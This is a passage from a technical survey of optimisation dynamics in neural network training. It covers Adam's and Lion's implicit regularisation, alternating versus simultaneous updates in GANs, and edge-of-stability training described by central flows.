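The guarantee about minima doesn't carry over to the simplified Ẽ either. Near a typical minimum of E, the loss grows with the square of the distance, but ‖∇E‖₁ grows in proportion to the distance. With c negative, the minimum of E is therefore a local peak of Ẽ. The formula for Ẽ assumes gradients much larger than √ε, which cannot hold at a minimum, so this peak does not mean that Adam moves away from minima. In the full equation, with ε above zero, the correction is zero wherever the gradient is zero.

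### Experiments with full-batch Adam

Cattaneo and colleagues first checked how closely the corrected update tracks Adam. They trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST images for 100 epochs, with β = 0.9, ρ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The largest difference in any weight stayed small throughout. But training was full-batch, so the run had only 100 updates, and at these settings the predicted coefficient is about a hundredth of its standard value.

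They also ran Adam on the curved-valley model with the loss ½(3/2 − 2ab)², starting from the same point as Barrett and Dherin, (2.8, 3.5). Increasing β moved the path towards smaller gradients in the one-norm, and increasing ρ moved it away from them. A larger step size moved the path towards smaller gradients when β was well above ρ and away from them when ρ was larger, as the formula predicts.

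The main experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with ε = 10⁻⁸. The runs lasted thousands of epochs, until the network classified the training images almost perfectly. In one series, β stayed at 0.99, and N rose and test accuracy fell as ρ increased. In the other, ρ stayed at 0.999, and N fell and test accuracy rose as β increased. The first series used five random starts per setting and the second used three. A small convolutional network and a vision transformer showed the same pattern.

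These trends agree with the sign of the correction and appear in three kinds of network. They don't show that the correction causes the change in accuracy, because β and ρ also affect how stable training is. When ρ is much larger than β, the loss has large, irregular spikes that no smooth path can follow. The researchers limited these spikes by keeping β and ρ fairly close, which leaves out the settings with the strongest predicted effect. Full-batch Adam also often trains near the edge of stability, where their assumption of bounded derivatives is doubtful. A more direct test would be to add a term to the loss that cancels the predicted correction and see whether accuracy recovers.

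Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that anti-regularisation may help to explain reports that adaptive optimisers such as Adam find sharper minima and do worse on new data than plain stochastic gradient descent. Moving every parameter by up to r in the worst direction raises the loss by about r‖∇E‖₁, so rewarding this norm should favour steeper surroundings. But as with gradient descent, the penalised quantity has the same lowest value at every minimum, so any effect on the final sharpness must come from the path training takes. The explanation also has to allow for transformers, on which Adam often does better than plain stochastic gradient descent. Cattaneo and colleagues note that language-model training can spend a long time near a solution that fits the data, where ε weakens the effect, but they consider this account incomplete.

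### Why Lion's memory term nearly vanishes

For AdamW with ε close to zero, removing the memory gives the same coefficient as for Adam, which is −990h at the standard settings. Weight decay adds a second term, equal to ∇E·θ − E multiplied by λ times that coefficient. Cattaneo and Shigida conclude that memory anti-regularises AdamW whenever ρ is larger than β, as it almost always is.

Lion's memory has hardly any effect in the same calculation. Replacing old gradients by the current one slightly changes the number whose sign Lion takes. If that number is well away from zero, its sign stays the same, and so does the update. Cattaneo and Shigida first smooth the sign function, replacing sign(g) by g/√(g² + ε), because their theorem requires derivatives. The correction for each parameter is then proportional to

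ε/(g² + ε)^(3/2),

which goes to zero with ε at any fixed nonzero gradient.

At g = 0, though, the same factor is 1/√ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Lion's steps have a fixed length, so near a minimum its parameters keep jumping across the points where their gradients are zero. Mini-batch noise also flips the signs of small gradients, and averaging old gradients then changes many updates. The calculation therefore shows that memory has little effect while gradients keep a definite sign, but it doesn't establish this for all of training.

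Cattaneo and Shigida suggest that Lion may perform better on new data because it lacks the anti-regularisation. The performance results come from the team that introduced Lion in 2023, which compared the complete optimisers. Lion and AdamW also differ in step length and in how they respond to noise, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of the memory term. The ResNet-50 experiments give some indirect support, since accuracy rose as the predicted anti-regularisation weakened, but they did not include Lion. AdamW with β equal to ρ would be a useful comparison, because its memory term also vanishes when ε is negligible. If the absence of that term explains Lion's advantage, this version of AdamW should close much of the gap.

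### Adam near a set of minima

Adam can reduce sharpness when gradient noise continues after the loss has become small. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) study an overparameterised network that has reached a connected surface of minima. They add fresh random noise to the training labels at every step. The noise keeps pushing the parameters off the surface and the gradient pulls them back, and over a long time the parameters drift along the surface.

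With this label noise, plain stochastic gradient descent drifts towards a smaller trace of the Hessian,

tr(H) = Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ,

the sum of the curvatures along the individual parameters. Li and colleagues prove that Adam, when ε is negligible, can settle only where the surface offers no first-order reduction in

Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ.

The square root comes from Adam's denominator. Under label noise, the average squared gradient of parameter j is proportional to Hⱼⱼ, so Adam divides its steps by a multiple of √Hⱼⱼ. The noise then spreads θⱼ by an amount whose variance is proportional to 1/√Hⱼⱼ. Each parameter pushes the run towards lower Hⱼⱼ with a force proportional to this variance, and

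(1/√Hⱼⱼ)∇Hⱼⱼ = 2∇√Hⱼⱼ.

Plain stochastic gradient descent spreads the parameters equally in all directions off the surface, so the forces add up to the gradient of the ordinary trace.

The two measures can rank minima differently. Suppose the diagonal of the Hessian is (1, 1) at one minimum and (2.25, 0) at another. The first has the lower trace (2 against 2.25), but the second has the lower sum of square roots (1.5 against 2). Adam's measure, the sum of square roots, favours minima with the curvature concentrated in a few parameters. But in the curved valley ab = 0.6, the measures are a² + b² and |a| + |b|, and both are smallest where a and b are equal.

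This result is compatible with the anti-regularisation result because the two describe different stages of training. The 2024 analysis covers full-batch Adam for on the order of 1/h steps, or about a thousand at h = 0.001. Li and colleagues analyse noisy Adam near the minima for on the order of 1/h² steps, or about a million at the same h. In their limit, the momentum parameter β does not affect the drift.

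Their theorem also requires 1 − ρ to shrink in proportion to h², and it leaves out weight decay. The error bound is of order h^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so reducing it tenfold takes a step size 10,000 times smaller. The theorem establishes the direction of the drift in the limit of small steps, but its guarantee is weak at ordinary step sizes.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on a regression problem with 10,000 unknown weights, of which only 50 were nonzero. They wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v². For this model, minimising the trace amounts to minimising Σ|w|, and minimising Adam's measure to minimising Σ√|w|, which favours sparse solutions more strongly. As the number of training examples grew, Adam's test loss dropped suddenly towards zero at about 420 examples, while the test loss of plain stochastic gradient descent fell more gradually.

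They then replaced √ν in Adam's denominator with ν^λ, where λ now stands for the power, and varied λ. According to the theory, this version minimises Σ Hⱼⱼ^(1−λ), so a very small λ should give nearly the same solutions as plain stochastic descent. But even a small positive λ produced the same sudden drop as Adam. Preconditioning clearly matters in this problem, but the change in the sharpness measure may not fully explain why.

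In a second problem, the network had to recover a low-rank matrix, one whose rows are all combinations of a few independent rows, as a product of two or five matrices. Adam reached a smaller Σ√Hⱼⱼ than plain stochastic gradient descent but a larger trace, and its test error was higher at a similar training error. Earlier work had linked a small trace to low-rank solutions in this problem. Σ√Hⱼⱼ depends on the curvature along individual parameters, so reducing it suits a problem whose answer has few nonzero weights. A low-rank matrix may have no zero entries, so reducing Σ√Hⱼⱼ may not help.

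## Two networks trained against each other

All the methods so far lower a single loss. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design from 2014, has two. A generator with parameters θ turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator with parameters φ estimates the probability D that an image is real. In the original version, both losses come from one function,

E = average of log D over real images + average of log(1 − D) over generated images.

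The discriminator's loss is −E and the generator's is E, so any change that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. This makes training a zero-sum game with the two networks as players. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a point where neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters.

The program can update both players from their old parameters (simultaneous updates), or update the discriminator first and then compute the generator's gradient against the new discriminator (alternating updates). This choice isn't part of either loss. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners mostly use alternating updates to train GANs, although simultaneous methods have been studied extensively.

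### A game that goes round in circles

In the simplest game, one player chooses a number x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. With infinitely small steps they follow

x′ = −y, y′ = x.

This is the frictionless oscillator again, so the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) and never reaches it. Updating x and y simultaneously is explicit Euler, which makes the point spiral outwards. Updating y first and then using the new y to update x is symplectic Euler, which keeps the point on an ellipse for h below 2.

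*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both results for this game and also covers the average of all positions so far. With alternating updates, the average approaches the equilibrium, and its distance after t steps is of order 1/(ht). With simultaneous updates, even the average diverges.

The same difference appears when x and y are long vectors and the game is xᵀBy for some matrix B. Simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if h is below 2/σ, where σ is the largest factor by which B stretches a vector. (The theorem in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* also includes h = 2/σ, but in the xy game with h = 2 the point drifts away at a steady rate.) *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019)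 adds that alternating updates preserve volume. Because the updates also stay bounded, the players return arbitrarily close to their starting point infinitely often.

Alternation also helps when the players can choose only from a restricted set, such as lists of probabilities. The usual measure is regret, which is how much worse a player did than the best fixed choice would have done. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) bounds the average regret after K rounds by a multiple of K^(−2/3), compared with the classical K^(−1/2) for simultaneous play.

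### Half of the opponent's move

Let u(φ, θ) and v(φ, θ) be the velocities of the discriminator and the generator in the original flow. In the zero-sum GAN, u = ∇_φE and v = −∇_θE. In *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) derived the first correction for both kinds of update.

With equal step sizes, a simultaneous update is one explicit Euler step for the pair, so the general formula −½f′f applies to both players together. Splitting it between them gives

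u₁ = −½u_φu − ½u_θv
v₁ = −½v_θv − ½v_φu,

where u_θ is the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to θ, and so on.

Alternating updates change only the generator's step, which now starts from the discriminator's new parameters, φ + hu:

hv(φ + hu, θ) = hv + h²v_φu + …

The extra h²v_φu turns the last term of v₁ from −½v_φu into +½v_φu.

In a smooth flow, each network's gradient changes continuously as the other network moves, so over one step it reflects, on average, the other's parameters halfway through their move. A simultaneous update uses the other network's old parameters and so misses half of that move. When the networks alternate, the second update uses the first network's new parameters, which overshoots the halfway point by the same amount, so the correction has the opposite sign.

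Rosca and colleagues call u_φu and v_θv self terms, because each contains only one player's velocity, and u_θv and v_φu interaction terms. In a zero-sum game, all four are gradients of squared gradient lengths. Each player then has a modified loss, which adds these multiples of the squared gradients to its original loss:

| | Player's own squared gradient | Other player's squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
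| Simultaneous, either player | +h/4 | −h/4 |
| Alternating, discriminator (moves first) | +h/4 | −h/4 |
| Alternating, generator (moves second) | +h/4 | +h/4 |

The self terms are the usual gradient-norm penalty. A negative interaction term lowers a player's modified loss where the opponent's gradient is large, so it counteracts the opponent's own penalty on that gradient.

In the xy game, the gradient for x is y, which does not depend on x, so the self terms have no effect. With simultaneous updates, the interaction terms add −(h/4)x² to the loss for x and −(h/4)y² to the loss for y. Both push outwards, which produces the spiral. If x moves second, its term becomes +(h/4)x² and pulls inwards. Over a full turn, this pull cancels the push on y.

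Near the equilibrium of a larger zero-sum game, stability depends on the eigenvalues of the corrected equation's Jacobian. If their real parts have a positive sum, the equilibrium is unstable. Rosca and colleagues' formula for simultaneous updates with equal step sizes changes this sum by

−(h/2)(‖E_φφ‖² + ‖E_θθ‖²) + h‖E_φθ‖²,

where each ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of a block of second derivatives. The self terms can only lower the sum. The interaction terms raise it, and do so most where the players' parameters are strongly coupled. With alternating updates, the interaction part disappears from the sum.

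One of the paper's examples has E = φθ − 0.045(φ² + θ²) and h = 0.2. Simultaneous updates double the distance from the equilibrium about every 36 steps, while alternating updates halve it about every 4,300 steps. The original flow circles the equilibrium forever because its eigenvalues have no real part, although the paper describes it as convergent. With the same two losses, the players can therefore circle, diverge or converge, depending on the step size and the order of updates.

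Alternating updates can also do harm. Suppose the two players are the early and late layers of one classifier and share a single loss. Simultaneous updates are then ordinary gradient descent. If the layers take turns, the late layers' modified loss contains −(h/4) times the squared gradient of the early layers, which works against the usual penalty. Rosca and colleagues tested this with a small network on MNIST and a step size of 0.08. Taking turns led to larger gradients, a less stable loss and lower accuracy, as expected from the negative sign.

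### When a player has no modified loss

The original xy game already lacks a single objective, since its motion runs in a circle. With simultaneous updates in a zero-sum game, the two modified losses are −E + R and E − R, where

R = (h/4)(‖∇_φE‖² − ‖∇_θE‖²).

The discriminator's correction runs down the slope of R and the generator's runs up it. The combined correction is therefore not, in general, the gradient of one function. (It is in the xy game, where R is a function of x plus a function of y.)

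If the discriminator's loss E_D and the generator's loss E_G are unrelated, a player may not have a modified loss of its own. The discriminator's interaction term contains the derivative of ∇_θE_D with respect to φ, multiplied by ∇_θE_G. The natural candidate for a function with this gradient is the product ∇_θE_D·∇_θE_G, but its gradient with respect to φ has a second term, from the derivative of ∇_θE_G. When the two losses are equal or opposite, the two terms are the same and half the product has the required gradient, but otherwise it usually doesn't.

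For example, let one player control a and b with the loss ac, and let the other control c with the loss bc. After the first correction, simultaneous updates move a and b with velocities

a′ = −c − (h/2)b, b′ = 0.

No loss can have these downhill directions, because its slope along a would have to change with b while its slope along b was zero everywhere. This obstacle first appears at order h² for gradient descent on a single loss, but it can appear at order h in a game.

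Rosca and Deisenroth recover a loss for each player with the same device they used for a known order of batches. They hold the opponent's gradient at its value at the start of the step. For simultaneous updates, the discriminator's modified loss is then

E_D + (h/4)‖∇_φE_D‖² + (h/2)∇_θE_D · ∇_θE_G(start).

The printed coefficient of the self term is h/2, but the paper's own flow gives h/4. In the example, the last term is (h/2)ab₀, with b₀ fixed, and its slope along a is now correct at the start of the step.

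The opponent's update moves θ by −h∇_θE_G(start), which changes E_D. To first order, the last term subtracts half of that change. This term expresses the same missing half of the opponent's move as part of a loss.

As with the batches, each step needs new loss functions, so the players have no fixed objectives over a whole run. We also learn little about the game from the existence of such a loss, because any velocity at a single point is the gradient of some linear function. If we froze the entire interaction term at its starting value, it too would be such a gradient, with the same order of accuracy.

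### Experiments with image generation

Rosca and colleagues trained GANs, with millions of parameters in each network, to generate images like those in CIFAR-10. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 and no momentum to isolate the effect of discrete steps. They measured quality mainly with the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each generated image to a class and the images cover many classes. The same networks scored about 7.5 when trained with Adam.

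Alternating updates did much better than simultaneous ones across a grid of step sizes and five random starts, and most simultaneous runs failed to learn. Simultaneous updates with equal step sizes for the two players also did worse than a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which follows the original flow far more closely. This suggests that discretisation error was hurting training, although the Runge–Kutta method needs four gradient evaluations per step.

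The researchers then cancelled the interaction terms directly by keeping simultaneous updates and adding the opponent's squared gradient, multiplied by a quarter of the player's step size, to each player's loss. In the xy game, this almost stops the outward spiral but doesn't produce convergence. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h⁴/4 instead of 1 + h², so at h = 0.1 it grows by 0.0025% a step instead of 1%. For a similar GAN with one parameter per player, Rosca and colleagues show that coefficients above h/4 make the modified flow converge.

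On CIFAR-10, cancellation greatly improved the best runs with simultaneous updates. They matched the Runge–Kutta method and reached the same peak score as Adam, though they took more iterations. Because the coefficients were derived from theory in advance, this is stronger evidence than an experiment with a tuned penalty. An earlier method, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds terms of the same form but with a coefficient the user must choose. The researchers tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the results depended heavily on the choice. For a step size of 0.01, the predicted coefficient is 0.0025.

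Two further tests support the division into helpful and harmful terms. Cancelling the interaction terms and also doubling the self terms gave worse results than cancellation alone, so a stronger gradient penalty does not explain the gain. With alternating updates, where the generator's interaction term should help, cancelling both interaction terms sometimes made the results worse, while cancelling only the discriminator's made them less sensitive to the step sizes.

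The improvement was not reliable from run to run. At the best pair of step sizes, 50 runs with cancellation from different random starts had a mean score of 5.61 and a standard deviation of 2.34. More than half scored above 7, but others learned almost nothing. When each component of the gradient was limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, about another tenth of the runs scored above 7, so very large gradients probably caused some of the failures. Rosca and colleagues warn that cancellation may not help at every choice of step sizes.

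The evidence for their prediction about unequal step sizes is weaker. With step sizes h_D for the discriminator and h_G for the generator, their formula for alternating updates gives the generator's interaction term the coefficient (2h_D − h_G)/4. The term should help when this coefficient is positive, which happens when h_D/h_G is above one half. They tried ratios from 0.1 to 5, and alternating training worked best at the higher ratios, while simultaneous training did not. But they chose the discriminator's step size first, so a ratio of 0.1 also meant a generator step ten times as large, which could make training worse by itself.

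The threshold of one half also depends on the convention for measuring time. The 2021 analysis uses a separate clock for each player, so one update takes the discriminator to time h_D and the generator to time h_G. Rosca later repeated the analysis with a common clock and found that the generator's interaction term then has the helpful sign at every ratio. Both versions have the same order of error after one update, but the common clock describes the xy game better. Alternating updates keep that game bounded at any ratio if the product of the two step sizes is below 4. The equation with separate clocks wrongly predicts an outward spiral whenever the player who moves second takes the larger steps.

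Many GANs use a different generator loss, the average of −log D over generated images, which avoids weak gradients early in training. With this non-saturating loss the game is no longer zero-sum, and Rosca and colleagues found little difference between simultaneous and alternating updates.

Rosca and Deisenroth offer an explanation based on how heavily each image is weighted. The discriminator's interaction term weights the current generated images by 1/(1 − D), so images that fool the discriminator get the most weight. The generator's own update uses the same weights in the zero-sum game. With the non-saturating loss, it instead weights images by 1/D, which is largest for images that the discriminator rejects, where the interaction term is weak. (They describe the direction of the effect as if the discriminator minimised E, so the sign needs reversing, but this doesn't affect the weights.)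 The explanation fits the earlier result, but they did not test it with new experiments.

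## Training at the edge of stability, where the series fails

Even without an opponent, a single network training on its full dataset usually ends up oscillating in a way that the modified loss cannot describe. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, a small vision transformer trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and a step size of h = 0.01. The sharpness S rose steadily, as it tends to in neural networks for reasons that nobody fully understands, and reached 2/h = 200 at about step 2,900.

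The parameters then began to bounce from side to side along the most sharply curved direction, further each time, and the loss started to rise. On a quadratic loss, they would have diverged. Instead, the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the bouncing died down and the sharpness began to climb again. For the rest of the run, the sharpness hovered around 200, while the loss fluctuated over short stretches but fell over long ones. Cohen and four other researchers named this regime the edge of stability in 2021.

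On a quadratic, the backward error series converges only while hS is below 1, so in this run it had already failed in the sharpest direction when S passed 100. The failure does little harm at first. Cohen and colleagues find that even the plain gradient flow of E stays close to gradient descent until S reaches 2/h. This is probably because between 1/h and 2/h gradient descent still converges to the valley floor in the sharp direction, as the flow does, so the difference between them soon disappears. Above 2/h, gradient descent moves away from the floor while the flow still converges to it.

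### Why the sharpness falls

A valley with two parameters shows the mechanism. Let x measure the distance from the valley floor and y the position along it, with

E = ½yx² − cy

for some small positive c. On the floor, where x = 0, the sharpness is y. The loss falls as y grows, so gradient flow moves along the floor into ever narrower parts of the valley. Gradient descent follows

x → (1 − hy)x, y → y + h(c − ½x²).

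While y is below 2/h, x shrinks and y climbs by about hc per step. Once y passes 2/h, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2c, y starts to fall, and the run moves back to where the valley is wider.

The gradient of the stated loss pushes the run towards the wider part of the valley, without any correction for the step size. At a fixed distance from the floor, the loss is lower where the walls are less steep, so the downhill direction on the wall leans that way. This affects a run at every step while it bounces between the walls, but not if it stays on the floor.

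The same argument works for a general loss. Cohen and colleagues credit it to Damian, Nichani and Lee, who called the effect self-stabilisation. Suppose the parameters are at θ + xu, where θ now stands for the middle of the oscillation and u is the Hessian's top eigenvector. Expanding the gradient around θ gives

∇E(θ + xu) = ∇E(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S + terms of order x³.

The term xSu produces the bouncing. The term ½x²∇S comes from the third derivatives of E and points towards higher sharpness, so a step against the gradient reduces the sharpness. Because x is squared, bounces to either side have the same effect.

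### Averaging out the oscillation

Over many bounces x averages to zero, so the term xSu drops out. If σ² is the average of x², the middle of the oscillation follows

θ′ = −∇E − ½σ²∇S.

To find σ², Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/h. Along this path it changes at the rate

dS/dt = −∇S·∇E − ½σ²‖∇S‖²,

and setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇S·∇E)/‖∇S‖².

The resulting equation is called the central flow. In the toy valley, ∇S is (0, 1) and the gradient on the floor is (0, −c), so σ² = 2c, which is the value of x² at which y stops changing. If the plain gradient flow would lower the sharpness on its own, σ² is zero and training leaves the edge of stability.

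Substituting σ² back into the flow gives

θ′ = −(∇E − ((∇S·∇E)/‖∇S‖²)∇S).

The bracket is the gradient of E without its component along ∇S. The central flow is therefore steepest descent on the stated loss, subject to the sharpness not exceeding 2/h. Cohen and colleagues prove that E never rises along this flow, and that at any given point it falls no faster than under plain gradient flow.

The actual parameters sit on the valley walls, so their loss is higher than the loss along the central flow. The average of ½Sx² at S = 2/h is σ²/h, and adding this to the loss along the central flow predicts the smoothed training curve.

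Often several eigenvalues reach 2/h. A covariance matrix Σ then replaces σ², and the requirement that no eigenvalue rise above 2/h again determines it. In the vision transformer run, a second eigenvalue reached 2/h at about step 3,600. Throughout the run, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent while the gradient flow of E drifted far away. The central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillations in each direction, although the oscillations looked erratic. The researchers repeated the comparison on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer for sequences and the sequence model Mamba.

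### A constraint in place of a penalty

At any moment the central flow descends E + ½σ²S, but σ² keeps changing, so this is not one fixed modified loss. The constrained version does have a fixed objective, E. Apart from setting the speed, the step size only determines which parts of parameter space training can enter.

This changes which minima training can reach. The gradient-norm penalty leaves every local minimum of E in place, but gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/h. *Rod Flow* illustrates this with the loss √(1 + x²y²). Every point on the two axes is a minimum, and its sharpness is the square of its distance from the origin. Gradient flow stops at the first minimum it reaches. With h = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only within √20, or about 4.5, of the origin, and from a sharper starting point it oscillates until it is within that distance.

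Instability can also move a run out of a local minimum. Barrett and Dherin stressed that their penalty cannot do this. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) gives a one-parameter example with a narrow local minimum and a broader, lower one. Full-batch gradient descent with a small step stops in the narrow minimum. With a larger step h, the curvature there exceeds 2/h, and the run escapes to the broader minimum.

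The constraint can also leave the loss higher than gradient flow would. In the toy valley, E keeps falling along the floor, but the run gets no further than y = 2/h. A network can keep making progress in many other directions.

Larger steps lower the limit on sharpness, so they should lead to flatter solutions even without a gradient-norm penalty. Barrett and Dherin found that networks trained with larger steps had flatter loss surfaces, and took this as support for the penalty. But the limit on sharpness predicts the same pattern for any runs that reached the edge of stability.

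### RMSProp at the edge

Cohen and colleagues first analyse a simplified version of RMSProp that keeps a single running average ν for the whole network, so its effective step size is h/√ν. The algorithm starts to oscillate when this step size times the sharpness exceeds 2.

Oscillation brings this product back down in two ways. It lowers the sharpness, as in gradient descent, and it makes the gradients larger, which raises ν and shortens the steps. At the edge, the effective step size averages 2/S, the largest that is stable at the current point, even though the optimiser never computes the sharpness.

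At the edge, the learning rate h therefore sets the strength of the penalty on sharpness and does not determine the effective step size. The simplest case is when ν has no memory, so every step has length h. The run then bounces between points about h/2 on either side of the valley floor, and σ² is about h²/4. A larger h pushes training into flatter regions, where the effective step size 2/S is larger.

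Full RMSProp, with a separate ν for each parameter, behaves similarly. Its averages often settle close to values that solve an optimisation problem involving the Hessian, even though the program computes only gradients. When Cohen and colleagues removed the curvature penalty from the RMSProp central flow, the flow moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly.

This effect is in the opposite direction to the backward error result for RMSProp, in which the correction works against small gradients. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different quantities and regimes. But full-batch RMSProp usually reaches the edge of stability early in training, because ν falls as the gradients shrink, which makes the steps longer. This happens even on a quadratic, where the sharpness is constant. The anti-regularisation that Cattaneo, Klusowski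 and Shigida derived may therefore describe only a short part of such a run, which would make it a weaker explanation for reports that adaptive optimisers find sharper minima.

RMSProp is also further from having a single objective. The central flow of the simplified version is not a gradient flow, even with ν as an extra coordinate, and it has no obvious quantity that always decreases.

### Testing the gradient-norm penalty on real runs

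Cohen and colleagues also compared real training runs with the flow of E + (h/4)‖∇E‖². While training was stable, this modified flow tracked gradient descent better than gradient flow (the flow of E) did, but gradient flow was already close. Most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow arose at the edge of stability, where the modified flow also failed. They therefore left the penalty out of their central flows.

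In the toy valley at hS = 2, gradient descent reverses x at every step without changing its size. Under the modified flow, x instead shrinks to e⁻⁴ of its value, about 2%, in the time of one step. The modified flow therefore does not reproduce the oscillation or the push on the sharpness that results from it. Along the valley floor, the penalty is constant at hc²/4, so the modified flow moves past y = 2/h just as the plain gradient flow does.

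The penalty therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect of finite steps in full-batch gradient descent on these networks. This conclusion does not necessarily extend to all training, for several reasons.

The experiments skip the very beginning of training, because Cohen and colleagues ran the optimiser for 10 to 15 steps and started the flows from the point it had reached. Gradients are often largest in those first steps, and Barrett and Dherin expect the penalty to matter most then. Cohen and colleagues accept that the penalty might improve their flow in this phase, but they think the effect is probably negligible in the long run.

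Some runs never reach the edge of stability. In the curved valley ab = 0.6 with h = 0.025, the sharpness stays well below the threshold 2/h = 80. Finite steps still move the end point, and the modified loss accounts for most of the shift.

The comparison did not include momentum, which strengthens the penalty by a factor of 19 at β = 0.9. But that factor applies only in directions where hS is below about 0.003, so the modified loss still fails in the sharp directions where the oscillation takes place. The stronger penalty could still affect slow movement along flat directions.

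The comparison was also full-batch, so it cannot rule out that the disagreement penalty of mini-batch training matters.

### What an explicit penalty does to the threshold

Much of the evidence that gradient penalties help comes from runs in which researchers added one to the loss. Barrett and Dherin, for example, reported a gain of 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 from doing so. At the edge of stability, an explicit penalty also changes the sharpness at which training becomes unstable, which the implicit penalty does not do.

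Take E = ½Sx² and add μ‖∇E‖². The new loss is

½(S + 2μS²)x²,

so gradient descent is stable only while S + 2μS² is below 2/h. With h = 0.01, as in the vision transformer run, the highest stable values of S are:

| Explicit coefficient μ | Highest stable sharpness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.0025 (equal to h/4) | 124 |
| 0.01 | 78 |

A run with μ = 0.01 should therefore level off at a sharpness of about 78 instead of 200, and this lower limit could explain any improvement in test accuracy. The implicit penalty does not lower the limit, because it only describes the steps that gradient descent already takes, and those steps become unstable at 2/h. So the success of an explicit penalty, even one with exactly the coefficient h/4, does not show that the implicit penalty matters in ordinary training.

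The same problem affects attempts to replace a large step with a small step plus an explicit penalty. Smith, Dherin and colleagues ran penalised training with a step size of 0.002 and found that the best penalty coefficient, 0.016, matched the best step size for training without the penalty. On a full-batch quadratic, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 125 with the large step and 1,000 with the small one, but adding the penalty lowers the second limit to about 297. The two limits are then much closer together, and the runs might agree for that reason alone. These figures are only a rough guide to the experiment, which used mini-batches.

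A cleaner test would keep both runs well below their stability limits throughout, or at least compare each run's sharpness with its limit. If the small-step run still matched the large-step run only with the penalty, this would be good evidence for the modified loss.

Novack, Kaur and colleagues found that penalising the gradients of blocks of 128 images raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, while penalising those of blocks of 2,560 lowered it. Both penalties reduce the highest sharpness at which training is stable, so that alone is unlikely to explain the gain with small blocks.

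### Three timescales

The derivation of the central flow relies on the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/h. It also averages over the oscillations without defining the averaging period precisely. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for a limit in which gradient descent approaches the central flow. The usual limit, h going to zero, doesn't work because 2/h goes to infinity, so training never reaches the edge.

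Berthier keeps the step size h fixed and writes the loss as E = G + εF, where ε is small. G has a valley of minima, and F adds a slope along the valley floor. The loss E/ε with step size εh would produce the same steps, so a small ε means the valley walls are very steep compared with the slope of the floor.

The toy valley has this form, with G = ½yx², F = −y and ε = c. Near the edge, let e = y − 2/h be the excess sharpness. Each step multiplies the size of x by 1 + he and changes e by h(c − ½x²). A positive e makes the bounces grow, large bounces make e fall, a negative e makes the bounces shrink, and e then rises again. If these swings are small, each takes about 2π/(h√(2c)) steps. With h = 0.3:

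| c | One full bounce | One swing of the sharpness | Time for y to rise by 1 before the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 steps | 148 steps | 333 steps |
| 0.0001 | 2 steps | 1,480 steps | 33,000 steps |
| 0.000001 | 2 steps | 14,800 steps | 3.3 million steps |

As c shrinks, the bounces, the swings and the movement along the floor separate into three very different timescales. Berthier uses the standard method of multiple scales, which treats these as independent time variables, and expands the path in powers of √ε. The leading term is the central flow, which moves down the slope of F along the valley floor with the sharpness limited to 2/h. The bounces and swings appear in the next term. The derivation also defines σ² precisely, as the mean squared size of the bounces over one full swing.

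It also explains some details of real runs. When only one eigenvalue is at the edge, the swings either die away or slowly grow, depending on the shape of the valley walls. In Berthier's example, they grow if the walls are symmetrical and die away if the walls are lopsided enough. In neural networks they usually die away, but it is not yet known why.

When two or more eigenvalues are at the edge, the swings persist. Keeping all these eigenvalues at 2/h requires the bounces to have a particular covariance matrix, usually of rank above one. Bounces of constant size and direction give a matrix of rank one, so when the required rank is higher, the bounces must keep changing to produce the right matrix on average. In a small network that Berthier trained, the swings faded while one eigenvalue was at the edge and grew when a second reached it.

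The argument is formal, meaning that it matches terms of the same order in ε without proving that the expansion converges or bounding the terms it leaves out. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The analysis also assumes that the valley is straight and that the sharpness stays at or below 2/h in the limit.

This last assumption can fail. In a valley with no slope across the floor, nothing pushes x away from zero, and x becomes exponentially small while y is below 2/h. After y passes 2/h, the bounces take a long time to grow back, and meanwhile the sharpness rises far above the limit. In Berthier's simulation, the eventual correction was so large that the run diverged. Adding a small constant slope across the valley restored the central flow. Berthier conjectures that some disturbance of this kind is always necessary, though noise or rounding errors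 could also provide it.

Other models keep the swings instead of averaging over them. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the bounces its own equation. This size responds to the sharpness with a delay, so the model reproduces the overshoot when training first reaches the edge. The central flow holds the sharpness at 2/h there. On a convolutional network, both flows matched the training loss, and their parameters stayed closer to each other than to those of gradient descent. Berthier compared the central flow with *Edge Flow*, *Rod Flow* and another recent model. The newer models produce swings, but often with the wrong size or timing, so they are only slightly more accurate than the central flow.

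### Where the central flow breaks down

The central flow becomes less accurate as the step size grows. With very large steps, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which never happens under the central flow. Large spikes in the gradient can also make the real run deviate from the predicted path.

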